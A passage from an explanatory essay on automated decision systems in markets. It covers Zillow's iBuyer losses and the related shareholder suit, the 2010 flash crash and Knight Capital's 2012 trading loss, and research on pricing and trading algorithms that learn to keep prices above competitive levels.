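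The last row is the closest to 2021. When any owner can find a buyer within a month, few will accept a lower price for a quick sale, and those who still come to an iBuyer are mostly people whose houses it has overvalued. In this simulation, about 80% of the houses that iBuyers bought after a favourable signal turned out to be faulty. In the real market, the typical listed house found a buyer within 30 days in 67% of American metropolitan areas in June 2021, up from 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues conclude that iBuyers needed to shrink to avoid losses, but they decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded.

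This is a persuasive explanation of why Zillow lost money, but less so of how much it lost. The hidden repair in the fitted model costs $1,490, about a twentieth of Zillow's write-down of $31,000 per house. The records end in 2018, before Zillow had bought many houses, and valuation errors may have been much larger in the turmoil of 2021. Even so, undisclosed defects probably don't account for the full write-down.

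### Managers who raised the offers

The shareholders blamed Zillow's managers. They alleged that Zillow was falling behind its competitors and launched "Project Ketchup", that managers began adding up to 7% to the algorithm's prices, and that purchases more than doubled within a quarter. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised these allegations in order to rule on a procedural question, and made no finding on whether they were true.

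The effect of such an add-on is easy to see in the earlier example.

| Model's error | Original offer | Owner accepts? | Offer plus 7% | Owner accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$20,000 | $320,000 | Yes | $342,400 | Yes |
| None | $300,000 | Yes | $321,000 | Yes |
| −$20,000 | $280,000 | No | $299,600 | Yes |
| Average overpayment | $10,000 | | $21,000 | |

Every owner now accepts. For every three offers, Zillow buys three houses instead of two, and its total overpayment rises from $20,000 to $63,000. It buys the extra house for $400 less than its value, so the whole increase comes from paying more to the two owners who would have sold anyway.

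The add-on also changes the cause of the overpayment. At the original prices, all of it comes from adverse selection. With the add-on, nobody refuses, so there is no selection and the whole $21,000 comes from the add-on. The contributions of selection and overriding therefore can't be added together, and the size of the loss alone isn't enough to determine how much each mattered.

On a $400,000 house, 7% is $28,000, which is close to the actual write-down of about $31,000. An add-on of the alleged size could therefore explain most of the loss. But a price forecast that was 8% too high would produce the same figure, and the witnesses disagreed about whether the add-on was different from a forecast.

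An anonymous former senior data scientist cited in the complaint said that Zillow applied the add-on to the calculated price without changing its algorithms. He believed it averaged 7% to 8% across the country by July 2021, whereas the Wall Street Journal had reported 7% as the upper end. A former pricing analyst said the amounts grew from about $10,000 to as much as $100,000 and affected 90% of offers by September. He thought they reflected the machine-learning team's view of what houses would be worth in 60 to 90 days, although he could give no specific basis for this. He said that when analysts complained, the team was "completely adamant" that the amounts were correct. If he was right, the add-on was itself a forecast, and the dispute is partly about which of Zillow's staff made the error.

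Both sides also had reasons to prefer their own version. Zillow had told investors that it was buying more houses because of better pricing models and strong demand. The shareholders needed to show that this was misleading, and a deliberate add-on would help them. An unpredictable market was a more comfortable explanation for the company.

### When an override helps

People who override a model can improve its decisions if they have information that the model lacks. An analyst who sees that a house backs onto a motorway can lower the offer, which reduces adverse selection. Raising every offer by the same percentage uses no information about individual houses, so it leaves the model's errors in place and slightly enlarges them.

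Some uniform correction was reasonable in the spring of 2021, because Zillow had good evidence that its models were underestimating growth. The difficulty was deciding how large to make it and when to stop. Resale prices were the right guide, but they arrive slowly. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers resold only about half of their houses within three months. The number of houses bought was available at once; according to the former data scientist, his team ran a dashboard of offers, acceptances and purchases, which it updated daily and executives could consult.

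The number of purchases was a proxy for whether the business was big enough to make money, and raising offers reliably increases purchases. If managers set the add-on by watching purchases, every increase would have looked like a success for months before the bad resales came in. The data scientist said that purchases were back on track by about August, but he did not think Zillow then removed the add-on. A fixed cap on the number or value of unsold houses would have limited the damage whatever the managers believed.

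The add-on may also have disabled an existing human check. The pricing analyst said he could change other values in his spreadsheet but not the add-on. He was sometimes asked to review houses that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days, and he always concluded that they would have sold at his original price. He may be biased, since Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations. Still, his account suggests that "human override" is too simple a description, because, as he describes it, a rule from above overrode the people whose job was to correct the model case by case.

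Zillow could also raise its offers by budgeting less for repairs, because it subtracted their cost from what it paid for a house. The shareholders alleged that Zillow cut both the amount of repair work and the rates it paid contractors, and one former employee put the cut in rates at about 20%. A contractor told Business Insider that Zillow paid $1.35 a foot for painting when Redfin, another iBuyer, paid $2.25. According to the complaint, many contractors turned to other customers and unrepaired houses piled up. Zillow agreed that it had a backlog but blamed shortages of labour and materials across the economy. It was paying $225 a day for each house and was now buying three times as many as it sold.

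### The lawsuit

Shareholders sued in November 2021, after Zillow's share price fell by 32% in two days. They claimed that executives had misled them about the business. A trial would have examined the pricing system only where it was relevant to that claim.

In August 2024 the district court allowed people who had bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 to sue as a group. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2025, saying that Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired", according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. The judges were deciding only whether the group claim could continue, so this was not a verdict on the model. Zillow denied fraud. Its lawyers said it had disclosed the risks of a new venture that "simply did not work out".

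The Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026. On 28 October Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash, about $48 million of it from insurers, without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The shareholders' law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), said it would ask the district court for preliminary approval, after which class members can object or withdraw before the court makes a final decision. No court has ruled on whether the market, the owners' choices or the managers' add-on caused the losses, and none will in this case if the settlement goes through.

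## The 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital loss: automated trading

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% in under five minutes and recovered over the next quarter of an hour, with no news to explain either movement. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, ran faulty trading software for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. By comparison, Zillow's house-buying division lost $422 million over three months.

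The two events had different causes. In the flash crash, a program sold at the pace its operator had specified, but that pace depended on a misleading proxy. At Knight, a technician's mistake reactivated code that nobody intended to use.

### A selling program that followed volume

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the flash crash. Their staffs released joint findings in September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their reconstruction of the crash at length.

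The 2010 flash crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale makes money if the index falls. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on the day of the crash, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. It used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

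Selling the whole order at once would have pushed the price down, and trading volume is usually a fair guide to how much the market can absorb. But volume includes purchases by traders who don't intend to keep what they buy. If one trader buys a contract from the fund and sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, the exchange records three trades, even though the third trader may not intend to keep the contract either.

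High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold few positions for long, can generate a lot of this volume. Traders call this the "hot potato" effect, and Kyle explains in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that it made the fund's program sell faster.

As a hypothetical example, suppose other traders trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, total volume is 20,000 + kS. In the next minute it sells 9% of that volume, or 0.09 × (20,000 + kS).

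| Minute | Sales if k = 1 | Sales if k = 8 | Sales if k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 3,096 | 3,744 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 4,029 | 5,844 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 4,701 | 8,111 |
| 5 | 1,978 | 5,185 | 10,560 |

When k is 8, sales level off at about 6,400 a minute. When k is above 1/0.09, or about 11, sales keep growing until the order runs out or something stops the trading. Demand from buyers who hold on to their contracts is the same in all three columns. The extra volume comes from contracts passing through more hands, and the program responds by selling more, which creates a feedback loop.

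The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and had nearly recovered by 3:08.

By then the selling had spread to shares, partly because some traders were buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Some dealers kept placeholder orders to buy at a penny, and when the serious buy orders ran out, automatic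 sales went through at that price.

A price limit on the fund's program, such as a rule to stop selling for ten minutes after a 2% drop, would have broken the loop. But it would also have left the fund unprotected during the kind of fall it wanted to hedge against.

### The dispute over causes

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to blaming one customer's order. It said the order accounted for less than 9% of trading while it ran, and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again.

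These figures are weaker evidence against blaming the program than they seem. The program sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of sales fell whenever volume was growing quickly. If volume doubled in a minute, the program would make only 4.5% of the sales. Its share of volume also understates its effect, because so much of the volume was contracts passing between traders.

The program's sales are better compared with the gap between long-term selling and long-term buying. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by behaviour and found that, during the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The program sold 35,000, about the size of the whole gap. This doesn't prove that the program caused the fall, since other traders might have behaved differently without it, but it makes the order hard to dismiss as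 a cause.

CME Group's claim that the market was already troubled is better supported. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said that there was "no one culprit", that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day, and that sellers were struggling to find buyers before the program started.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts from the previous three days' trading and found no significant change in how the group's holdings moved with prices as the market fell. These traders bought at first, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the selling. Shortly before the five-second pause, they sold about 2,000 of those contracts as prices dropped further. The evidence suggests that they did not start the crash, but made it worse through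 their normal habit of quickly selling what they had bought.

That study used records of completed trades, so it could not detect orders that traders placed and then cancelled. Such orders became important in 2015, when the US government charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with "spoofing", which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), his software placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the current price, then moved them whenever the price moved so that almost nobody could accept them. Of 19,888 such orders over several years, only 90 traded even in part.

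The trick worked because many trading programs treat a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to drop. Once programs relied on the balance of orders as a proxy for supply and demand, Sarao could profit by faking that balance, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

On the day of the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao's orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). In the consent order that settled the civil case without a trial, he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders. The consent order links that imbalance to a loss of buyers, and that loss to the crash, but does not find that he alone caused the crash. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to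 the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

There are good reasons to doubt that he had a large effect. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues examined the complete record of orders, including cancellations, and found little or no relationship between orders as far from the current price as his and later price changes. They concluded that he was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the joint report's explanation fits the data. The consent order's figures also suggest a small effect on ordinary days. While his program ran, the price fell on average by more than one "tick", the smallest possible step, about 0.025%. The E-mini's final fall of nearly 5% was close to 200 ticks. Still, Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an unusual reaction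 by other firms' programs, whose code they have not seen.

Another explanation concerns the links between exchanges. Traders normally keep a share's price similar across exchanges by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) presents what it calls suggestive evidence that this process broke down, leaving the fund to rely on buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash. This could explain why an order of that size did so much damage, and it is consistent with the joint report.

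### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

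In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code and reused Power Peg's old on/off setting to activate the new code. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting turned on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when it should stop. In response to 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. In 37 of the companies, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors traded at distorted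 prices.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the monitoring screen did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers tried to fix the problem while the router was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and this turned on Power Peg on those servers too.

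The Knight loss came from a software deployment error. Power Peg was not searching for profitable trades or learning from data, so a better objective would not have prevented the loss. The case matters for optimisers because it shows how little a human supervisor can do at this speed. Knight accumulated unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, and the staff who were watching had 45 minutes to respond but made the problem worse. The account where the positions collected had a limit of $2 million, which it would have reached in about a second at that average pace, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order.

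Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges over its controls, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

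### Limits on each firm's orders

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. It had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, and the main requirements took effect in 2011. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic checks that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if their price or size looks like a mistake, or if they appear to be duplicates. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

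Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, and its chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the accident. The SEC found that the initial assessment had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Several controls checked orders entering the router, but Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving it. A suitable check would ensure that the shares traded for an order never exceed the number the customer asked for.

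The law firm WilmerHale also concluded, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, that firms need controls to halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal. One trading group at Knight had switches that automatically stopped some strategies if they breached profit and loss limits, but the router had none. Knight also had no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it instead.

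An off switch can also cause harm. A broker that disconnects may leave customers' orders unfilled and be unable to sell what it has just bought. If many firms set their switches to respond to the same sharp price move, they may all stop trading at once, leaving too few buyers in a falling market. Switches triggered by a firm's own errors, such as trading more shares than a customer ordered, carry less of this risk because other firms are unlikely to trigger theirs at the same time.

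### Halts and price bands

Limits at each firm would not have stopped the flash crash, because the fund's order was legitimate and most traders' systems were working. Exchanges therefore also stop trading when prices move too far. Under the rules Nasdaq describes, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and stops again at 13%. After 3:25 p.m., only a 20% fall stops trading, for the rest of the day. The flash crash took the broad market 9% to 10% below its opening level, so it would probably have triggered today's first halt.

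The halt mechanism worked in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 12 March the S&P 500 lost 7% within six minutes of opening and trading stopped at 9:36, as Morris (2020) reported in *Circuit breakers kick in on Wall Street for second time*. Whether the halts calmed anyone is harder to judge, because investors were reacting to real news and nobody can observe the same morning without a halt. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, counts four halts that month and only one earlier, in 1997. There were none in 2025 or in 2026 up to early June, by which time the largest one-day fall of 2026 was 2.64%. Those years therefore don't show how a halt would affect the trading programs now in use.

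The five-second pause in the E-mini is often cited as proof that very short halts can work. It started automatically when a chain of orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. CME Group credits it with bringing back buyers and starting the recovery. The timing is consistent with that, but Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later, which may have led traders to withdraw because they could not trust the prices they saw. Shortly after the pause, the late reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery began around then. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say the pause may still have been necessary.

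The pause clearly did not protect other markets. More than three minutes after it ended, Accenture's shares fell to one cent. Within weeks the SEC was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. According to Convex Trade, a trading software company, the present version, called "limit up/limit down", pauses trading in a share if its price moves more than a set percentage from a recent reference price. With a reference price of $40 and a 5% limit, for example, a fall below $38 would trigger a pause.

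The bands limit how fast a share can fall but not how far, because the reference price moves with the market. A share that lost 4% in each of five successive periods would fall 18% in total without leaving a 5% band. Bands and halts would also miss slower harms, such as trading programs learning to compete less aggressively with each other, because prices might never jump. The rules for shares also do not cover every market, and Kirilenko and colleagues note that US government bonds had their own flash event on 15 October 2014.

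## Pricing algorithms that learn to charge more in experiments

Programs that learn to compete less aggressively are a concern in shops and petrol stations as well as on stock exchanges. Firms that agree to keep prices high form a cartel, which competition authorities can prosecute. If they reach the same prices only by watching and reacting to each other, economists call it tacit collusion, which competition law usually does not prohibit.

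People are not very good at tacit collusion. In early laboratory experiments it was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four. Economists have been testing, mostly in simulated markets, whether software is better at it.

### Two sellers and a table of values

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two programs each sold one product that cost 1 to make. Buyers chose one product or neither, and a lower price attracted more buyers, but not all of them. In each period, both programs simultaneously picked one of 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each program had access to both prices from the previous period. Its objective was to maximise its own profit, with each period's profit counting 95% as much as the previous period's.

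If each seller sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 a period. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.323. If one then drops its price to 1.58 for one period, it earns 0.355 and the other's profit falls to 0.214. This incentive to undercut normally pulls prices down.

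The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of situation and action. Here the situation s is the pair of prices from the last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, each with 15 possible prices, or 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future profit from charging price a now and the best available prices afterwards. After each period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

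new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that situation. The weight on future profits, δ, is 0.95. The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and was 0.15 in the main experiment.

Take the seller that drops from 1.78 to 1.58 and earns 0.355. Suppose its old entry for that move was 6.40, and the highest entry in the new situation is 6.20. The new entry is

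0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.38.

The estimate falls even though the price cut raised profit, because the cut leads to lower future profits. With enough repetitions, it would settle near 6.25. Staying at 1.78 for ever is worth 0.323 ÷ 0.05 = 6.46, so a program with these values would keep its price up.

A seller's prospects after a price cut are worse only if the other seller reacts to it, and nobody had programmed either seller to react. Both began by choosing prices at random, and the share of random choices halved roughly every 170,000 periods. A session ended when both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

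### Where the prices settled

To compare markets, Calvano and colleagues used a measure called the profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

The gain shows where the average profit per seller at the end (π̄) falls between the competitive profit (πᴺ) and the monopoly profit (πᴹ), so 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. In the main experiment the average gain was 0.85. It shrank under less favourable conditions, but mostly remained large.

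| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers (main experiment) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| Two sellers, large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| Two sellers, future weight δ cut to 0.35 | 0.16 |

The researchers then froze the programs' learned policies and forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. In sessions that had settled at a price of 1.78, the other seller then cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. The first seller also kept its price low in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The brief price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the first seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

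After a small forced price cut, both prices fell further in the next period. A seller that punishes undercutting would produce this pattern, since a system drifting back to its resting point would not lower prices further. "Punish" describes only the pattern of prices, because the programs could not communicate and had no goal except profit.

### Punishment or a failure to compete

Prices can also end up high because a program never learns that undercutting is profitable. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, so by that definition two sellers whose programs have merely failed to learn to undercut are not colluding. A more skilful competitor would soon take their customers.

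In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning sellers restricted their output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory of past actions. Sellers without memory can't punish a rival, so these had probably failed to learn. When Calvano and colleagues removed memory from their own programs, prices were almost competitive, as they also were when the programs gave the future little weight. With memory, about half of the sessions ended with each program's policy being the best possible reply to the other's, and in the rest neither program could have gained much by switching. Punishment therefore explains the high prices in Calvano's experiment better than a failure to learn does.

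It is less clear whether programs that use other learning methods also learn to charge more. John Asker and colleagues found that prices were lower when a program calculated, after each period, what every other price would have earned and updated its estimates for those prices too. Such a program can learn how profitable undercutting is without trying it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the disagreement comes from how the programs explore. They maintained that programs that try prices at random, and learn only from the prices they try, do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

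Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, make the broadest case against drawing conclusions from Q-learning. They argue that it can reach collusive prices only on timescales that don't matter to the firm. The discount factor in the main experiment helps to explain why. At 0.95 per period, profit 100 periods away counts for only 0.6% as much as profit today, yet the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. A firm that discounted future profit at this rate would gain almost nothing from the eventual collusion.

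They also object that the experiments commit every seller to the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, starting at the same moment. Real competitors would practically need a cartel agreement to arrange that. A seller would also have good reason to switch, because the first alternative pricing rule the critics tried earned more than Q-learning. They conclude that competition authorities don't yet need to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out an agreement or design them to collude.

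Calvano and colleagues' own tests support part of this. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old rival. But the new pairs recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Their finding that the finished policies were hard to exploit is also compatible with the criticism that Q-learning is easy to beat, because they left open whether a rival could exploit the programs while they were still learning, a stage a real firm would have to go through.

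Algorithms do not need to set prices simultaneously to learn to charge more. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018), two Q-learning sellers took turns setting prices. When they had few prices to choose from, they often settled on collusive ones. As the number of prices grew, they increasingly fell into cycles in which the price dropped step by step and then jumped back up. Average prices in these cycles were still above the competitive level, although the cycles were generally not a stable outcome for two sellers each trying to maximise profit.

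*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared Q-learning algorithms with people in the same simple market. With two sellers, a pair of algorithms kept prices higher than any pair that included a person, while a mixed pair kept them about as high as two people did. With three sellers, a market with one algorithm was more competitive than one with only people. Prices rose when most sellers used an algorithm and the remaining people were inexperienced. Whether a firm's pricing software harms buyers therefore depends on what its competitors use.

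### Simpler algorithms and newer ones

Bandit algorithms, which treat each decision as separate, are more practical for many sellers because they learn faster. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that one class of them ends up charging close to competitive prices in standard models of price competition. Algorithms in this class almost never choose an action whose average reward so far is clearly worse than another's. In simulations, most other common bandits also reached competitive prices.

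The exception was a method called upper confidence bound, or UCB, which picks the action with the highest plausible payoff. Two sellers running identical copies of it kept prices high. Klein reports an explanation from Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai: if sales figures contain little random noise, the two copies rate the same options as promising and start experimenting at the same time.

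Suppose two shops have no costs and can each charge £6 or £10. Their 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match.

| | Rival charges £6 | Rival charges £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges £6 | £300 | £600 |
| Shop charges £10 | £0 | £500 |

A shop earns more by charging £6, whatever its rival charges. But if the two shops always change price together, each one's records contain only the £300 from days when both charged £6 and the £500 from days when both charged £10, so each concludes that £10 is better. Neither has a record of the £600 it would earn by charging £6 while its rival charged £10. This is the problem with logs that contain only the options a system has chosen, but here two systems share the same gap.

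These sellers are not colluding by the strict definition, because they are not punishing anyone, but their customers still pay £10. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because a little independent randomness or a competitor using a different algorithm is enough to reveal the missing £600. In the simulations, mixing UCB with other algorithms quickly brought prices down to the competitive level, and having more than three sellers largely did the same.

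Results for deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network, are mixed. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) tested two widely used methods, PPO and DQN, against themselves, each other and Q-learning. Both generally ended closer to competitive prices than Q-learning did, and both quickly earned more than Q-learning sellers trained in advance. High prices were even less likely when one seller used PPO and the other used DQN.

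In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested another method, soft actor-critic, in Calvano and colleagues' market. This method updates its estimates for neighbouring prices together instead of one entry at a time, and learns where further experiments would be useful. Some pairs of algorithms took about 50,000 periods to reach high prices supported by punishments, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If prices change once an hour, the average at German petrol stations, 50,000 periods last nearly six years and a million last 114.

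That weakens the objection about time without removing it. The average profit gain in Frick's tests was about 0.3, less than the 0.4 that two sellers would get by pricing at random. In 36% of tests, the other seller's reaction made a one-period price cut unprofitable. But that share had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little to gain from cutting them, so the 36% isn't a clean measure of how often the programs learned to collude. The sessions in which prices were high and the rival visibly punished a cut are better evidence.

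Frick also tried PPO, which produced profit gains above 0.8 within about 5,000 periods, apparently by pricing high regardless of what the rival did. Deng and colleagues had found that PPO priced near the competitive level. Because the same method gave such different results, it would be rash to call an algorithm safe or dangerous based on its name alone. These simulation results also can't be applied to language models that set prices, because those models are already trained when they start.

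None of these markets is very realistic. Calvano and colleagues tested random swings in overall demand, but not lasting changes in one firm's costs that its rival can't observe. Such changes could make punishment harder, because a seller that sees a lower price has to work out whether its rival is undercutting it or has found a cheaper supplier.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The main evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and the government collects detailed price data from them. No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones had.

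The researchers looked for abrupt breaks in how each station set its prices, such as how many times a day it changed them, by how much, and how soon it reacted to a nearby competitor. They found the week with the sharpest break in each of four such measures, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. According to Competition Policy International, about 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

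A station might buy software just when its local market was changing for other reasons, so comparing adopters with other stations would not be enough. The researchers therefore used decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because a decision made for the whole brand is less likely to depend on one station's local market.

A working paper that Assad and her colleagues released in 2020 gives these estimates:

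| Local market | Change in profit margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Competing stations, on average | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

The margin is the gap between the retail price and the station's cost, so a 28% increase on a margin of 10 cents a litre would be 2.8 cents. The comparison with lone stations is the most informative part of the study, because if the software raised margins merely by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Margins rose only where there was competition to reduce, and in two-station markets only when both stations had changed how they set prices.

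The pattern is consistent with tacit collusion, but the researchers never saw the software and could not show how it produced the pattern. A break in pricing could also reflect a new manager or brand policy, and a headquarters that buys software may change its pricing strategy at the same time. The researchers reported no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software supplier.

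The software may not have learned by trial and error. Werner describes the petrol algorithms in the literature as neural networks trained on existing data. Fast repricing alone might also be enough to raise margins. If a station matches its neighbour's price cut within minutes, the neighbour wins few customers by cutting and may stop trying. Klein discusses theoretical work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which firms that update prices at different speeds charge higher prices without any learning. Margins at the German stations rose gradually over a couple of years, which looks like learning, but Q-learning that set one price an hour would have needed far longer. To find the cause, a regulator would have to obtain the software and test it against copies of its competitors, as Calvano and colleagues suggest courts could do.

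### Traders that hold back

Financial markets give programs many more chances to learn, since millions of trades can happen in days. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a securities market in which reinforcement learning programs take the place of several speculators with private information about an asset's value. Informed traders profit from the gap between the price and the true value, but their own buying closes it, so they do better as a group if they all trade cautiously.

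For example, suppose two speculators know that a share priced at £100 is worth £112, and each share they buy raises the price by 10p.

| | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 40 | £108 | £160 |
| Both holding back | 30 | £106 | £180 |

If one speculator holds back and buys 30 shares, the other could make £202.50 by buying 45, so each is tempted to buy more, just as a shop is tempted to undercut a rival's high price. When both resist, they earn more at the expense of the other traders, and the market price stays further from what the share is worth. The price is then a poorer guide for anyone who relies on it, such as a pension fund or a company raising money.

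Dou and colleagues found that the programs kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent, and that this could happen in two ways. According to Fair Observer, one is a "price-trigger mechanism", in which the programs punish signs of aggressive trading. In the other, the programs share the same learning biases. A simulated market can produce both punishment and a shared failure to learn, which suggests that the argument over Q-learning sellers may not have a single answer.

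Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, which the researchers rule out. The objection is fair as a point about the law and ordinary English, but it does not change the simulated profits or the less accurate prices. The simulation does not show that trading firms' programs behave this way now, and real markets have many more kinds of trader than the model does.

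### When every objective is right

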